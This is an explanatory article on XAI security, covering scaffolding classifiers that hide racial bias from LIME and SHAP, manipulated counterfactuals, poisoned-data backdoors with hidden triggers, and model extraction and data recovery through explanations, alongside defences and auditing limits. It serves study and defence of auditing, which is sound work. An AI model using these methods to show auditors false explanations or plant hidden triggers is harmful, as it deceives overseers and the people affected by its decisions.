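# Explainable AI and security: attacks on explanations, attacks that use explanations, and explanations as attack detectors

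## Explanation methods and the security questions they raise

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a set of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Many models, especially deep neural networks, are black boxes: people can see their inputs and outputs but cannot work out the reason for an output from the millions of numbers in between. Most XAI methods are post-hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces the explanation after training, without changing the model. Developers use explanations to find errors, auditors use them to check for discrimination, and people use them to contest decisions made against them. EU data-protection law requires a company to describe intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, as the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) sets out. The AI Act's *Article 86 Right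 to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), which has applied since August 2026, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision. However, the European Union has postponed the rules that classify and regulate such systems to 2 December 2027.

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a meta-survey, Saeed and Omlin (2021) collected the field's open problems from earlier reviews. They searched eight databases up to February 2021 and kept 58 papers, 50 of them surveys, from which they identified 39 challenges. Sixteen are general, such as the lack of an agreed definition of an explanation. Of the rest, two concern a model's design, ten its development and eleven its deployment. The journal version (Saeed and Omlin, 2023) appeared in *Knowledge-Based Systems*.

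Security is one of the eleven deployment challenges. The preprint covers it in three paragraphs, which draw on four of the 58 papers and raise two concerns. The first is confidentiality. A company may spend years of research on a model and regard what the model has learned as a secret. Outsiders can compromise that secret even when they see only inputs and outputs, and explanations give them more information. Saeed and Omlin therefore call for tools that explain a model while keeping it confidential. The second concern is attacks. An adversary can use what an explanation reveals to confuse the model or steer it to a chosen output, and can also manipulate the explanations themselves. These attacks may compromise integrity (an intrusion passes as normal traffic), availability (the system makes so many errors that nobody can use it) or users' privacy.

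These concerns are reasonable, but the section covers them thinly. It mentions manipulated explanations only in passing, without describing how anyone would produce them, and does not cover the use of explanations to detect attacks. A separate section on privacy discusses a legal conflict in which justifying a decision may require a company to keep, or even disclose, the personal data on which it trained the model. It does not address whether an outsider could infer facts about those data from the explanations alone.

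Saeed and Omlin's preprint defines explainability as providing insights to a particular audience to meet a need. They have in mind doctors, data scientists and rejected loan applicants. The definition is more useful here than the preprint's security section because it also allows for a hostile audience or a dishonest supplier of insights.

### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula s = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1, with both amounts in tens of thousands of euros. An applicant with income 4 and debt 2 scores 8 − 6 + 1 = 3. The average applicant, with income 3 and debt 1, scores 6 − 3 + 1 = 4. This formula is simple enough to understand without XAI, so readers can check each method's output against it.

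LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the ability to query the model. It makes altered copies of one input, collects the black box's output for each copy, and fits a simple model to those outputs, usually a linear formula with few terms. Write f for the black box, x for the original input, x′ for an altered copy and g for a candidate simple model. LIME chooses the g that minimises

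Σ πₓ(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the altered copies. The weight πₓ(x′) shrinks as x′ moves away from x, so g has to match f closely near the original input and may be badly wrong elsewhere. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which grows with the number of features that g uses.

Suppose LIME uses four altered copies of the applicant, each with one amount moved up or down by one unit. Incomes of 5 and 3 give scores of 5 and 1, and debts of 3 and 1 give scores of 0 and 6. A linear g with both features fits all four copies exactly and recovers the coefficients 2 and −3. If the penalty is so heavy that g may keep only one feature, g can no longer fit every copy. The copies are equally far from the applicant and carry equal weight, so the squared errors add up to 8 if g keeps debt and 18 if it keeps income. LIME therefore keeps debt, and the lender can tell the applicant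 that debt was the main local influence on the score.

The altered copies are artificial, which is important for security. This does little harm when the features are income and debt. But if the features include age and years of employment, random changes soon produce a twenty-year-old who has worked for thirty years. The explanation then depends partly on how the model treats people who could not exist.

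SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the features. It uses a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the proceeds of cooperation among players. To explain an applicant's score, SHAP starts from the average applicant, whose score is 4, and switches to the real applicant's values one at a time. Switching income first moves the score from 4 to 6, and switching debt then moves it from 6 to 3. In the opposite order, debt moves the score from 4 to 1 and income moves it from 1 to 3. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the score over all possible orders. Income gets +2 and debt gets −3, which add up to −1, the difference between the applicant's score of 3 and the average applicant's 4.

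Here the order makes no difference, because income and debt do not interact in the formula. If the score were income multiplied by debt, the average applicant would get 3 and this applicant 8. Income would add 1 if it went first and 2 if it went second, while debt would add 3 if it went first and 4 if it went second. The Shapley values would be the averages, 1.5 and 3.5, which again add up to the difference between the two scores. Two features have only two orders, but twenty have more than two quintillion, so software for complex models has to sample or exploit the model's structure instead of averaging over every order. SHAP usually takes its starting values from a set of real records instead of a single average person, which gives the same result for a linear formula. Like LIME, common versions of SHAP depend on invented inputs. The calculation above needed scores for applicants at (4,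 1) and (3, 2), and the lender may never have seen either.

LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, which assign one number to each feature for a single output. Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, call local, post-hoc attributions like these the most explored class of explanation in machine learning, and treat Shapley value estimates as the state of the art. According to them, methods that alter the input work with any model and are common for tabular data, while gradient-based methods are more specific to neural networks, which dominate work on images and text.

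An input gradient gives, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly. The loan formula's gradient is (2, −3) for every applicant, but a neural network's gradient varies with the input. Software computes it from the network's weights in a single backward pass. For an image classifier, the gradient has one number per pixel, or three if the image is in colour. Plotting the sizes of these numbers as an image produces a saliency map, whose bright regions mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the class score.

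Gradients measure sensitivity and SHAP values measure contribution, so the two can differ. For an applicant with income 3 and debt 2, the SHAP value for income is zero because this person's income is average, yet the gradient for income is still 2. An auditor who looked only at this applicant's SHAP values could wrongly conclude that the lender ignores income. That error would come from a mismatch between the auditor's question and the method, which is worth ruling out before suspecting deception.

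Counterfactual explanations are more practical because they describe what would have had to be different to change the decision. If the lender approves anyone who scores at least 4, the applicant at (4, 2) falls one point short. Raising income to 4.5 or lowering debt to about 1.67 would have been enough alone. If both may change and the method looks for the smallest move in straight-line distance, the result is an income of about 4.15 and a debt of about 1.77. All three are valid counterfactuals, and the choice among them depends on which changes the method's designer treats as easy. The Court of Justice said that this sort of information, on how far different personal data would have led to a different result, could be appropriate. It held that merely handing over an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

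### Three adversaries

Baniecki and Biecek write an explanation as a function of the model and the data. This is a useful way to sort the threats, because an attacker may tamper with the model, tamper with the data, or exploit the explanation without changing either.

The owner of a model controls it completely and may want to mislead an auditor. The lender, for example, might also mark people down for living in certain districts, and a regulator might ask it to explain a few hundred decisions. The lender would then want to keep every real decision the same while the explanations mention only income and debt. Baniecki and Biecek say such an attack must change the explanations while keeping predictions on the data nearly the same. One of their examples of where this would do harm is systems that advise judges on bail. One technique, the scaffolding attack, treats the artificial inputs created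 by LIME and SHAP differently from real applicants.

A user of the model has far less power. This person can submit inputs and read the replies, and wants to obtain either the model or the data behind it. *SoK* (2026), a systematisation of research on privacy attacks through XAI, distinguishes these attacks by what they compromise. Model extraction harms the model's confidentiality by using gradients, feature attributions or counterfactuals to help an outsider build a copy. Membership inference harms the people in the training data by establishing whether a given person's record was included. Model inversion tries to reconstruct private data, which may be training records or inputs submitted to the finished model. *SoK* also warns that papers use similar labels for materially different security boundaries, so success rates from different experiments often cannot be compared.

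The remaining adversary tampers with inputs or training data. The best-known method is the adversarial example, an input changed so slightly that a person would see no relevant difference, but the model misclassifies it. Formally, the adversary replaces x with a nearby x′ for which f(x) ≠ f(x′). The most famous examples are images, and Baniecki and Biecek cite one attack that changes a single pixel, but researchers first studied the problem on tabular data and text, where a misspelling or a swapped word may be enough.

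Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations both come from searching for a small input change that flips the decision. They differ in whether the facts being reported change too. Suppose the applicant at (4, 2) reports a debt of 1.6, which raises the score to 4.2, and the lender approves the loan. If the applicant really paid off part of the debt, the counterfactual has been used as intended. If the debt is still 2, the lender has approved someone it meant to refuse. A lender who publishes counterfactuals therefore helps dishonest applicants as well as honest ones, and cannot easily avoid this unless it verifies the inputs.

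A backdoor requires earlier access, because the adversary must plant hidden behaviour in the model, most often by poisoning the training data. The adversary later activates it with a trigger, a pattern that only they know. For example, a contractor who trains a more flexible scoring model for the lender might add fake records in which every income ending in 37 cents is paired with an approval. The finished model would score ordinary applicants normally and pass standard tests, but it would approve anyone who knew to report an income ending in 37 cents. Explanations could in principle expose this, since an attribution that puts heavy weight on the cents would look odd, and some defenders try to detect adversarial examples and backdoors from explanations. The same adversary can also attack the explanation instead of the decision, by making a small change to the input that changes the saliency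 map but not the predicted class.

Protecting against one of these adversaries can weaken protection against another. A lender who fears that users will copy its model has good reason to offer fewer and vaguer explanations, but a lender with something to hide can give the same reason. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, the EU Court of Justice requires it to give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the affected person may see. This helps more against a dishonest owner if the authority receives the model itself, because its experts can then look for a hidden rule about districts. If they receive only explanations, they have to rely on material that the owner had reason to falsify.

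## Models and inputs built to produce false explanations

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) presents the scaffolding attack, which preserves a model's biased decisions while keeping the bias out of the explanations. The attack exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP send to the model.

### The scaffolded classifier

The attacker owns a biased classifier f and has a sample of real records. Regulators and customers can query the deployed model but cannot look inside it. The attacker builds the disguise as follows:

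1. Make an altered copy of each real record as the explanation method would, by adding random noise (LIME) or swapping in some typical values (SHAP).
2. Train a detector to tell the real records from the copies. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees.
3. Write a harmless classifier ψ that ignores the sensitive feature, such as race, and relies on a decoy feature instead.
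4. Deploy a combined classifier e, which uses the detector to choose between the two:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data
e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants therefore get f's decisions, while LIME and SHAP mostly get ψ's outputs. The copies are often easy to spot. When Slack and colleagues plotted real records and LIME's copies in two dimensions, the two groups looked different.

They tested the attack on three datasets. COMPAS covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their scores from a tool that predicts reoffending. Communities and Crime describes 1,994 US communities, and German Credit describes 1,000 loan applicants. They made f as biased as possible by having it use only race in the first two datasets and only gender in the third. On COMPAS, f labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. The decoy was a made-up column unrelated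 to race in the first two datasets, and the loan rate as a percentage of income in German Credit.

The table gives results for the 10% of records that the researchers kept out of training. The first three columns of figures show how often the attack removed race or gender from first place in the explanation. The last two show how often e made the same decision as f.

| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Same decision as f (LIME attack) | Same decision as f (SHAP attack) |
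|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 100% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 100% | 80% |

The attack worked almost perfectly against LIME. For one COMPAS defendant, the decision depended entirely on race both before and after the attack, but LIME's weight for race went from −0.42 to 0 and its weight for the decoy feature went from 0 to 0.42.

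The attack worked less well on SHAP, especially with two decoys. In that version, ψ returned yes only when exactly one of the two decoys was present, so neither decoy determined the output alone. SHAP spread the credit over several features, and race sometimes still ranked first. Slack and colleagues think the credit spread because SHAP values must add up to a fixed total.

The attack on SHAP also made the deployed model e less biased than its owner intended. On Communities and Crime, e disagreed with the biased model f on a quarter of real records, which can only happen when the detector mistakes a real record for a perturbed copy and e uses the unbiased model ψ instead. Since ψ would agree with f about half the time by chance, the detector probably made this mistake on around half of the real records.

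The attack depends on the detector's accuracy. The researchers measured this on COMPAS with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. LIME resisted weak detectors but failed badly once the F1 score passed 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to change at about 0.45, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely. Changing LIME's settings, or the number of typical records that SHAP used, did not stop the attack. Switching methods helped more, because classifiers built to mislead LIME did not work against SHAP. However, an owner can prepare for both methods. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, combined a detector for LIME's copies with one for SHAP's and kept the model's accuracy close to the original.

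### Other ways to falsify an explanation

Model owners can manipulate counterfactuals too. Many counterfactual methods start from a person's record and improve it in small steps until no small step helps. The search can stop at a distant solution even if a closer one exists, and a slightly different starting point may lead to a different solution. In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained neural networks to exploit this. Their training also produced a small secret change, δ, which the owner can add to the records of favoured people before running the search.

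An auditor who tests ordinary records sees similar treatment of both groups. On Communities and Crime, the widely used Wachter's algorithm recommended changes averaging 35.7 units for the protected group and 35.3 for everyone else. Adding δ reduced the second figure to 1.8, about 20 times less. A lender could use this trick to give favoured applicants much easier advice on getting a loan. The reductions were smaller with three other methods, at 2.3 to 4.5 times. With one of them, DiCE, the groups already differed by 7 units without δ, so a careful auditor might have noticed the disparity.

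Attackers who control only the input can also change an explanation without changing the prediction. Slack and colleagues credit this finding to Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues. Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues then produced saliency maps of their choice by changing the input in ways that people could not see. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) write in *EXIAA* that earlier attacks of this kind had demanding requirements, such as access to the model's weights. Their own attack needs only predictions and explanations. To attack a photo of a dog, it finds the class that the model ranks second, say cat, and takes a cat photo that the model classifies with high confidence. It then faintly blends the pixels that mattered most in the cat photo into the dog photo.

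The results depended heavily on the model. In one test on ViT-B16, an image classifier, blending in the top 10% of the cat photo's positive pixels at 3% changed the explanation by 72%, while confidence in the predicted class changed by about one percentage point. Random noise at the same setting changed the explanation by 32%. On ResNet-18, an older classifier, the attack changed the explanation by 38% and noise by 35%, and noise had the larger effect when the attack used only the top 1% of pixels. The ResNet-18 result is therefore better evidence of unstable explanations than of a powerful attack. The attack is also designed only to change the explanation, not to control what it shows.

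Mia and Pritom tested six published attacks on systems that detect phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent shopping sites. Four of the attacks try to hide the importance of a chosen feature, such as whether a site uses HTTPS, and the researchers call all four highly effective. Scaffolding worked on every dataset and model they tried, but their other results were more mixed. One version of an attack that shuffles the model's outputs moved HTTPS from second place to last in the importance ranking, but two other versions left its importance visible. Another attack, which retrained the intrusion detector to mislead LIME, moved failed logins from first place to third but lowered the detector's F1 score from 82% to 77%.

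The two attacks that change individual inputs mostly failed. One barely altered the ranking of features. The other succeeded on 8% of the shopping-site samples and on none elsewhere, although its inventors had reported success rates of at least 97.5% on malware. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild it without the original code, which may explain part of the difference. Changes are also harder to hide in tables than in images. The attack produced web addresses with a fractional number of characters, which a simple check would reject.

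### Defences against scaffolding

One defence is to make the artificial inputs more realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, describe three methods that do this and weaken the attack. Neighborhood SHAP takes its replacement values from similar records, though Carmichael and Scheirer say it is unclear whether it keeps the mathematical properties that make SHAP attractive. EMaP alters records in ways that better preserve the overall shape of the data. CLIME needs experts to write rules about which inputs are possible, and works only with discrete data. SHAP's copies are already more realistic than LIME's, yet scaffolding still moved race out of first place for 84% of COMPAS defendants.

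Carmichael and Scheirer's own defence looks for signs of the switch between f and ψ. The auditor collects real records and the model's decisions on them. For any new input, a test called KNN-CAD finds the 15 nearest real records and checks whether the model treated them the same way. Write d_same for the distance to the neighbours that got the same decision as the new input, and d_other for the distance to those that got a different one. The score is

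d_other / (d_other + d_same)

If d_same is 3 and d_other is 1, the score is 0.25, which suggests that the decision does not match those for nearby inputs. A scaffolded classifier should produce many low scores on artificial inputs, because ψ classifies those inputs while f classified their real neighbours. The auditor therefore compares the scores for real and artificial inputs and raises an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold.

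On the same three datasets, this caught every attack without false alarms. Any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked with SHAP, but with LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. The range for LIME was this narrow because an undisguised COMPAS model had a gap of 0.11 and a disguised Communities and Crime model had a gap of 0.12. Each of these gaps varied by about 0.01 between runs. Carmichael and Scheirer could identify the thresholds that worked because they knew which models were disguised, but a real auditor has to choose a threshold without knowing that.

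The auditor can use the same scores to repair an explanation, by discarding artificial inputs with suspicious answers and generating new ones until there are enough. This made the sensitive feature prominent again in most tests. In one LIME test on Communities and Crime, race ranked second more often but did not return to first. The method needs realistic records, which may be expensive to collect, and a burst of artificial queries could alert the owner to the audit. Carmichael and Scheirer did not consider an owner who uses the disguise only some of the time.

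In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) tried to combine the strengths of LIME and SHAP by multiplying their values for each feature. On COMPAS, the accuracy of the combined explanations stayed above 0.8 until the attacker's detector reached an F1 score of about 0.75, then declined gradually. But each detector in this test targeted either LIME or SHAP alone, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test needs a detector designed for the combination. Multiplication is also risky because if LIME gives race a weight of exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the SHAP value is.

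### Proving that an explanation is genuine

A lender could also cheat in simpler ways than scaffolding, such as using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or rerunning LIME with different settings until race no longer appears in the explanation. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prevent both without making the lender reveal its model.

The lender first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each decision, the lender sends the customer a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the lender ran the agreed version of LIME on the committed model, while keeping the weights secret. The customer also supplies part of the random number that generates LIME's altered copies of the input, so the lender cannot pick copies that suit it.

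For standard LIME on small neural networks, the lender needed at most 1.5 minutes to produce a proof, and the customer needed about 0.12 seconds to check it. A variant called BorderLIME, which explains the nearest point where the decision changes, took 4.85 minutes to prove and 0.30 seconds to check. The networks had only two layers of 16 units each, so these results give little idea of how long proving and checking would take for a large model.

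ExpProof does not by itself stop scaffolding. The detector, f and ψ together form one fixed function, so the lender can commit to it. LIME would then run correctly on that function and produce the same misleading explanation, now with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues do not discuss this case directly. Their introduction cites Slack and colleagues' work among examples of model swapping, which commitments do prevent when the models are separate. But they say that ExpProof cannot help if the model itself is corrupt, such as one trained to make biased predictions with innocent explanations. They suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the owner trained the model.

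ExpProof would still make scaffolding harder. The model's architecture is public, so a detector with two branches would look suspicious, although an owner might train a single ordinary network to imitate all three parts. A commitment also stops the owner from removing the scaffolding before an audit and restoring it afterwards. This would make Carmichael and Scheirer's test more useful, because the auditor would be testing the same function that the public uses.

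### Can outsiders check an explanation?

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that the problem is not limited to particular attacks. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for errors, from adversarial ones, such as a rejected applicant challenging a bank. The applicant needs a true explanation to contest the decision or do better next time, but the bank would prefer one that nobody can contest.

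The bank may not need to lie, because a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues ran four explanation methods on the same prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. On the German Credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. A bank can therefore choose the method, settings and sometimes comparison data that suit it best, and every resulting explanation may be technically correct. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a society unwilling to give companies this discretion should forbid black boxes in such cases and require models that people can understand directly.

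Yadav and colleagues present ExpProof as a response to this argument. It removes the freedom to change methods or settings from one customer to the next, but somebody still has to choose the method at the start, and there is no true explanation to check that choice against. Carmichael and Scheirer reply more modestly that even an untrustworthy explanation method can help an auditor find models that cheat. This seems right, but it helps a regulator more than an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused a loan.

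Applicants could also pool the decisions and explanations they receive and look for contradictions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data this would take. It treats an explanation as a simple rule that should match the model within a region around one person. The auditor sees only a random sample of people, with their decisions and explanations, and estimates how often the rules are badly wrong. With enough data, this check should expose scaffolding, because LIME's rule would use the decoy while the decisions about similar real people depended on race.

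The difficulty is finding enough similar people. Let λ be the share of the population inside the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any auditing method, there are cases in which it gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time unless the sample is larger than roughly

c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the error that the auditor will tolerate and c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, regions a tenth of the size require about ten times as much data. They also give a method whose data needs grow in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions really is the main obstacle.

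These regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one artificial example with d features, a linear explanation either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population. With 20 features, that maximum is less than one person in a billion. The analysis does not cover explanations that lack a clear region or rule, such as SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditing is possible for some methods on tabular data with few features, but for complex models they see no way forward unless the auditor has more access to the model. Yadav and colleagues add that collecting many explanations is unrealistic for an individual customer.

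Bordt and colleagues suggest that auditors would often do better to test the decisions directly. This would have worked in Slack and colleagues' main experiment, where the disguised classifier for LIME made exactly the same decisions as f. A simple count by race would have shown that it labelled every African American defendant high-risk and nobody else. Subtler discrimination is harder to find. Slack and colleagues cite earlier work showing that bias is difficult to detect even in a completely transparent model when other features are correlated with race.

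## How explanations help attackers copy models and recover data

Accurate explanations carry a different risk, because they reveal part of the model. Suppose the lender keeps the formula s = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 1 secret, but gives anyone who submits an application a score and an input gradient. A query for the applicant with income 4 and debt 2 returns a score of 3 and the gradient (2, −3), which contains both weights. Income and debt contribute 8 − 6 = 2 to the score, so the constant must be 1. The attacker has the whole formula after one query. With scores alone, the attacker would have needed three queries to find the three unknown numbers.

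An explanation can also reveal personal data. With this formula, each SHAP value is the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. Say the weights are 2 for income and −3 for debt, and the averages are 3 and 1. If someone who knows these numbers obtains another applicant's SHAP values, +2 for income and −3 for debt, they can calculate that the applicant's income is 3 + 2/2 = 4 and debt is 1 + (−3)/(−3) = 2.

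### Copying a model

An attacker can copy a model without seeing its explanations by sending it inputs, collecting the answers and training a surrogate to imitate them, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. The copy may save the attacker from paying for the original, or let them prepare other attacks in private. Explanations help mainly because they can reduce the number of queries the attacker needs.

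*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extended the one-query trick to neural networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold. Such a network follows one linear formula until a unit switches on or off, then another. If two nearby inputs have different gradients, a unit has probably switched between them, and the difference between the gradients gives that unit's weights, apart from their sign. The attacker searches along a line for each switch, then solves a set of equations for the signs.

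For h hidden units and d input features, this takes a number of queries roughly proportional to h log h, under some conditions on the weights. With predictions alone, an attacker needs at least on the order of d × h queries. Gradients reduce the number of queries mostly because each gradient contains d numbers, while a prediction contains only one. An attacker who sees only numerical predictions can still estimate a gradient by changing one feature at a time, which takes d extra queries.

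For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate to match both the predictions and the gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they copied a small convolutional network to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 using predictions alone. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same type of network took 100 queries with gradients and 10,000 without. With two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of the input, which produces cleaner saliency maps, gave almost no protection. These results assume that the service returns gradients as numbers alongside its predictions. A blurry picture of a saliency map would give the attacker less information.

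For tabular data, counterfactuals are a more realistic source of leaks than gradients, which customers would struggle to interpret. *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs, 2020) describes an attack in which every query gives the attacker two labelled examples, the input and its counterfactual. A surrogate model trained on these pairs quickly learns where the decision changes.

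They tested this on Adult, a 1994 US census dataset, with a small neural network that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. After 1,000 queries, the surrogate's fidelity was 94–95% if the attacker had records from the same source, about 93% if the attacker knew only each feature's distribution, and 84–86% if the attacker made up inputs without that knowledge. A surrogate trained on predictions alone reached only 81%, even with 8,059 queries and realistic records. But part of this gap may come from a weak baseline. On COMPAS, the predictions-only surrogate improved from 71% to 85% when the attacker tried several network designs instead of using the target's design.

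Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that an attacker can copy a linear classifier exactly from a single counterfactual, provided that it is exactly the nearest point in straight-line distance. In the loan example, the nearest approved point to (4, 2) is about (4.15, 1.77). The shortest route to the line that separates approvals from refusals meets it at a right angle, so the changes of +0.15 and −0.23 are in the same proportion as the weights, 2 and −3. The new point also lies on that line, so the attacker knows the line's direction and position and can predict every decision, although the scale of the scores remains unknown.

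How much a counterfactual reveals depends heavily on how the service measures distance. If the service minimised the total of the two changes instead, it would advise the applicant only to lower the debt to 1.67. This reveals one point on the line but not the line's direction. For distances of this kind, Otto and colleagues show that p + 1 counterfactuals are enough for a model with p features, so three are enough for the loan model. If the service adds a safety margin to its counterfactuals, the attacker also needs an ordinary prediction for each one. The proofs assume that features can take any value, so they do not directly cover categories such as job type.

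*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents an attack that recovers decision trees and random forests exactly. These models split features at thresholds, and the nearest counterfactual reveals one of those thresholds. In the paper's example, the input (0.5, 0.5) has the counterfactual (0.5, 0.4), so the model must have a threshold at 0.4 on the second feature. The attacker divides the input space at that threshold and repeats the process in each part until no counterfactuals remain. With n thresholds spread over p features, the attack takes on the order of (n/p)^p queries in the worst case, which is about 1,000 for 30 thresholds on three features and about 59,000 for 30 thresholds on ten.

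This attack also needs a service that returns the nearest counterfactual inside any region the attacker chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that deployed services rarely offer this. The exact results are therefore warnings about how to design a counterfactual service, but weaker evidence about the risk from existing ones.

### How much does the explanation add?

A successful attack that uses explanations might have succeeded without them. *SoK* proposes a simple test:

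gain = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

Here M measures the success of attack A, o stands for the model's predictions, e for the explanations, K for the attacker's background knowledge and Q for the query budget. Only e may differ between the two runs. Many published comparisons don't meet this condition because they also change the surrogate's design or the way the attacker chooses queries. *SoK* identifies a cleaner comparison by Yan and colleagues, who trained image-classifier surrogates with and without explanations. Using explanations raised accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 9.25 on CIFAR-10.

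Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), in *AUTOLYCUS*, used LIME and SHAP explanations to copy simple tabular models, such as decision trees and logistic regression. Their attacker knows the type of model and the range of each feature, and usually has a few sample records. Each query returns a label and an explanation, and the explanation helps the attacker choose the next query. Oksuz and colleagues reported accurate copies with fewer queries than earlier attacks, but they tested the attack as a whole, so their results don't show how much the explanations contributed.

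Magara and colleagues analyzed AUTOLYCUS, an attack that uses explanations to copy models. Both LIME and SHAP rank features by importance, which helps an attacker choose which ones to change in the next query. By default, LIME also divides each numerical feature into four bins and might report that an income "between 3 and 5" raised the score. AUTOLYCUS uses the bin edges to choose new values. These edges are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the data that the service gave to LIME, although they look like thresholds in the model.

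The researchers tested five types of classifier on each of six datasets, 30 combinations in all. Choosing features by SHAP's ranking instead of at random changed fidelity by −0.16 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.77 to +1.35. LIME's ranking changed it by −0.64 points. In individual combinations, the effect of a ranking ranged from −15.4 to +9.8 points. LIME's bin edges, by contrast, added 6.66 points on average and up to 41.

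Attackers could mostly compute those edges themselves. In the 12 combinations where the edges clearly helped, edges computed from the attacker's own data did 0.71 points better on average than the service's. The attacker in this test had a tenth of each dataset, but on one dataset about crops, a single record per crop was nearly always enough. The service's edges were better when the attacker's data covered few classes. With data on only 6 of 17 crops, or 4 of 10 handwritten digits, the attacker did 5.41 points worse with self-computed edges than with the service's, but still 20.4 points better than with no edges.

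The table gives the fidelity of the copies under different conditions. CUTPURSE, the researchers' own attack, works without explanations. It combines edges the attacker constructs with more varied queries and a search for points where the model's decision changes.

| What guides the queries | Crops, logistic regression | Nursery applications, nearest neighbours | Average of all 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
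| No ranking or edges | 38.9% | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| LIME's ranking only | 39.5% | 80.5% | 69.6% |
| LIME's ranking and edges (AUTOLYCUS) | 80.4% | 81.5% | 76.3% |
| Home-made edges only | 82.3% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CUTPURSE | 91.6% | 71.0% | 80.1% |

Hiding LIME's edges would therefore stop AUTOLYCUS from using them, but it would not stop an attacker who adapts. On datasets with continuous features, CUTPURSE beat AUTOLYCUS by about 7 points when the service revealed the edges and by 16.3 when it hid them. CUTPURSE did worse than AUTOLYCUS on categorical datasets, such as the nursery applications, where percentiles mean little.

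Magara and colleagues limit their conclusions to the default versions of LIME and SHAP on tabular classifiers. They also assume an attacker who has relevant data, sees the model's probabilities and trains a surrogate of the same type as the target. They do not claim that explanations are harmless for neural networks, for data with very many features or for attackers who start with no data.

The ablation also tested only one use of SHAP, ranking the features. The SHAP values can reveal much more than the rankings. In the loan example, an applicant who knows the average income is 3 can divide the SHAP value of 2 by 4 − 3 to recover the exact weight for income. AUTOLYCUS never attempts this calculation, so the negligible gain from its rankings doesn't rule out a large leak from the values.

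### Guiding evasion and poisoning

Explanations can also help attackers who want to change a model's decisions. An attacker trying to evade detection can concentrate on the features with the largest attributions, and one who can tamper with training data can use explanations to choose more damaging changes. Sánchez Collado (2026), in *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, demonstrated both uses against models for electricity networks, including intrusion detectors. The attacker must also ensure that altered network traffic follows the communication protocol and describes something physically plausible. One defence he tested spreads importance over more features and removes fragile correlations, so an attacker gains less from influencing any one feature.

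### Recovering personal data

Membership inference can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trained a model solely on patients with a certain heart condition, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Models are often more confident about records they were trained on, and small changes to those inputs have little effect on the output, so the numbers in a gradient explanation tend to be close to zero and vary little. According to *SoK*, Shokri and colleagues used this variation to distinguish training records from others. The amount of leakage depended on the number of features and classes, and on how closely the model had fitted its training data. Explanations based on altered inputs could leak less than raw gradients.

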